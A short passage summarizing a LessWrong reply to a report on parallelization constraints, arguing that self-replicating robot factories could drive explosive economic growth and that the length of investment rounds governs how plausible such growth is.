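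A LessWrong post about the report, *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, replies that the economy could still grow explosively without such rapid progress in ideas. Once robots can do physical work, they can dig up resources and build more robots. Duplicating work is useful here because a second identical robot is worth about as much as the first. If a robot factory could build a complete copy of itself in a year, the number of factories would double every year until materials, energy or land ran short.

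Even then, a minimum wait would prevent output from becoming infinite by a given date, because only a limited number of investment rounds would fit before that date and each has a finite return. But growth could still be enormous, and the length of a round would largely determine how plausible that growth was. To become 1,000 times larger in six years, an economy with two-year rounds would have to multiply its investment by ten in each of three rounds. With weekly rounds, it would need a gain of only 2.2% per round.
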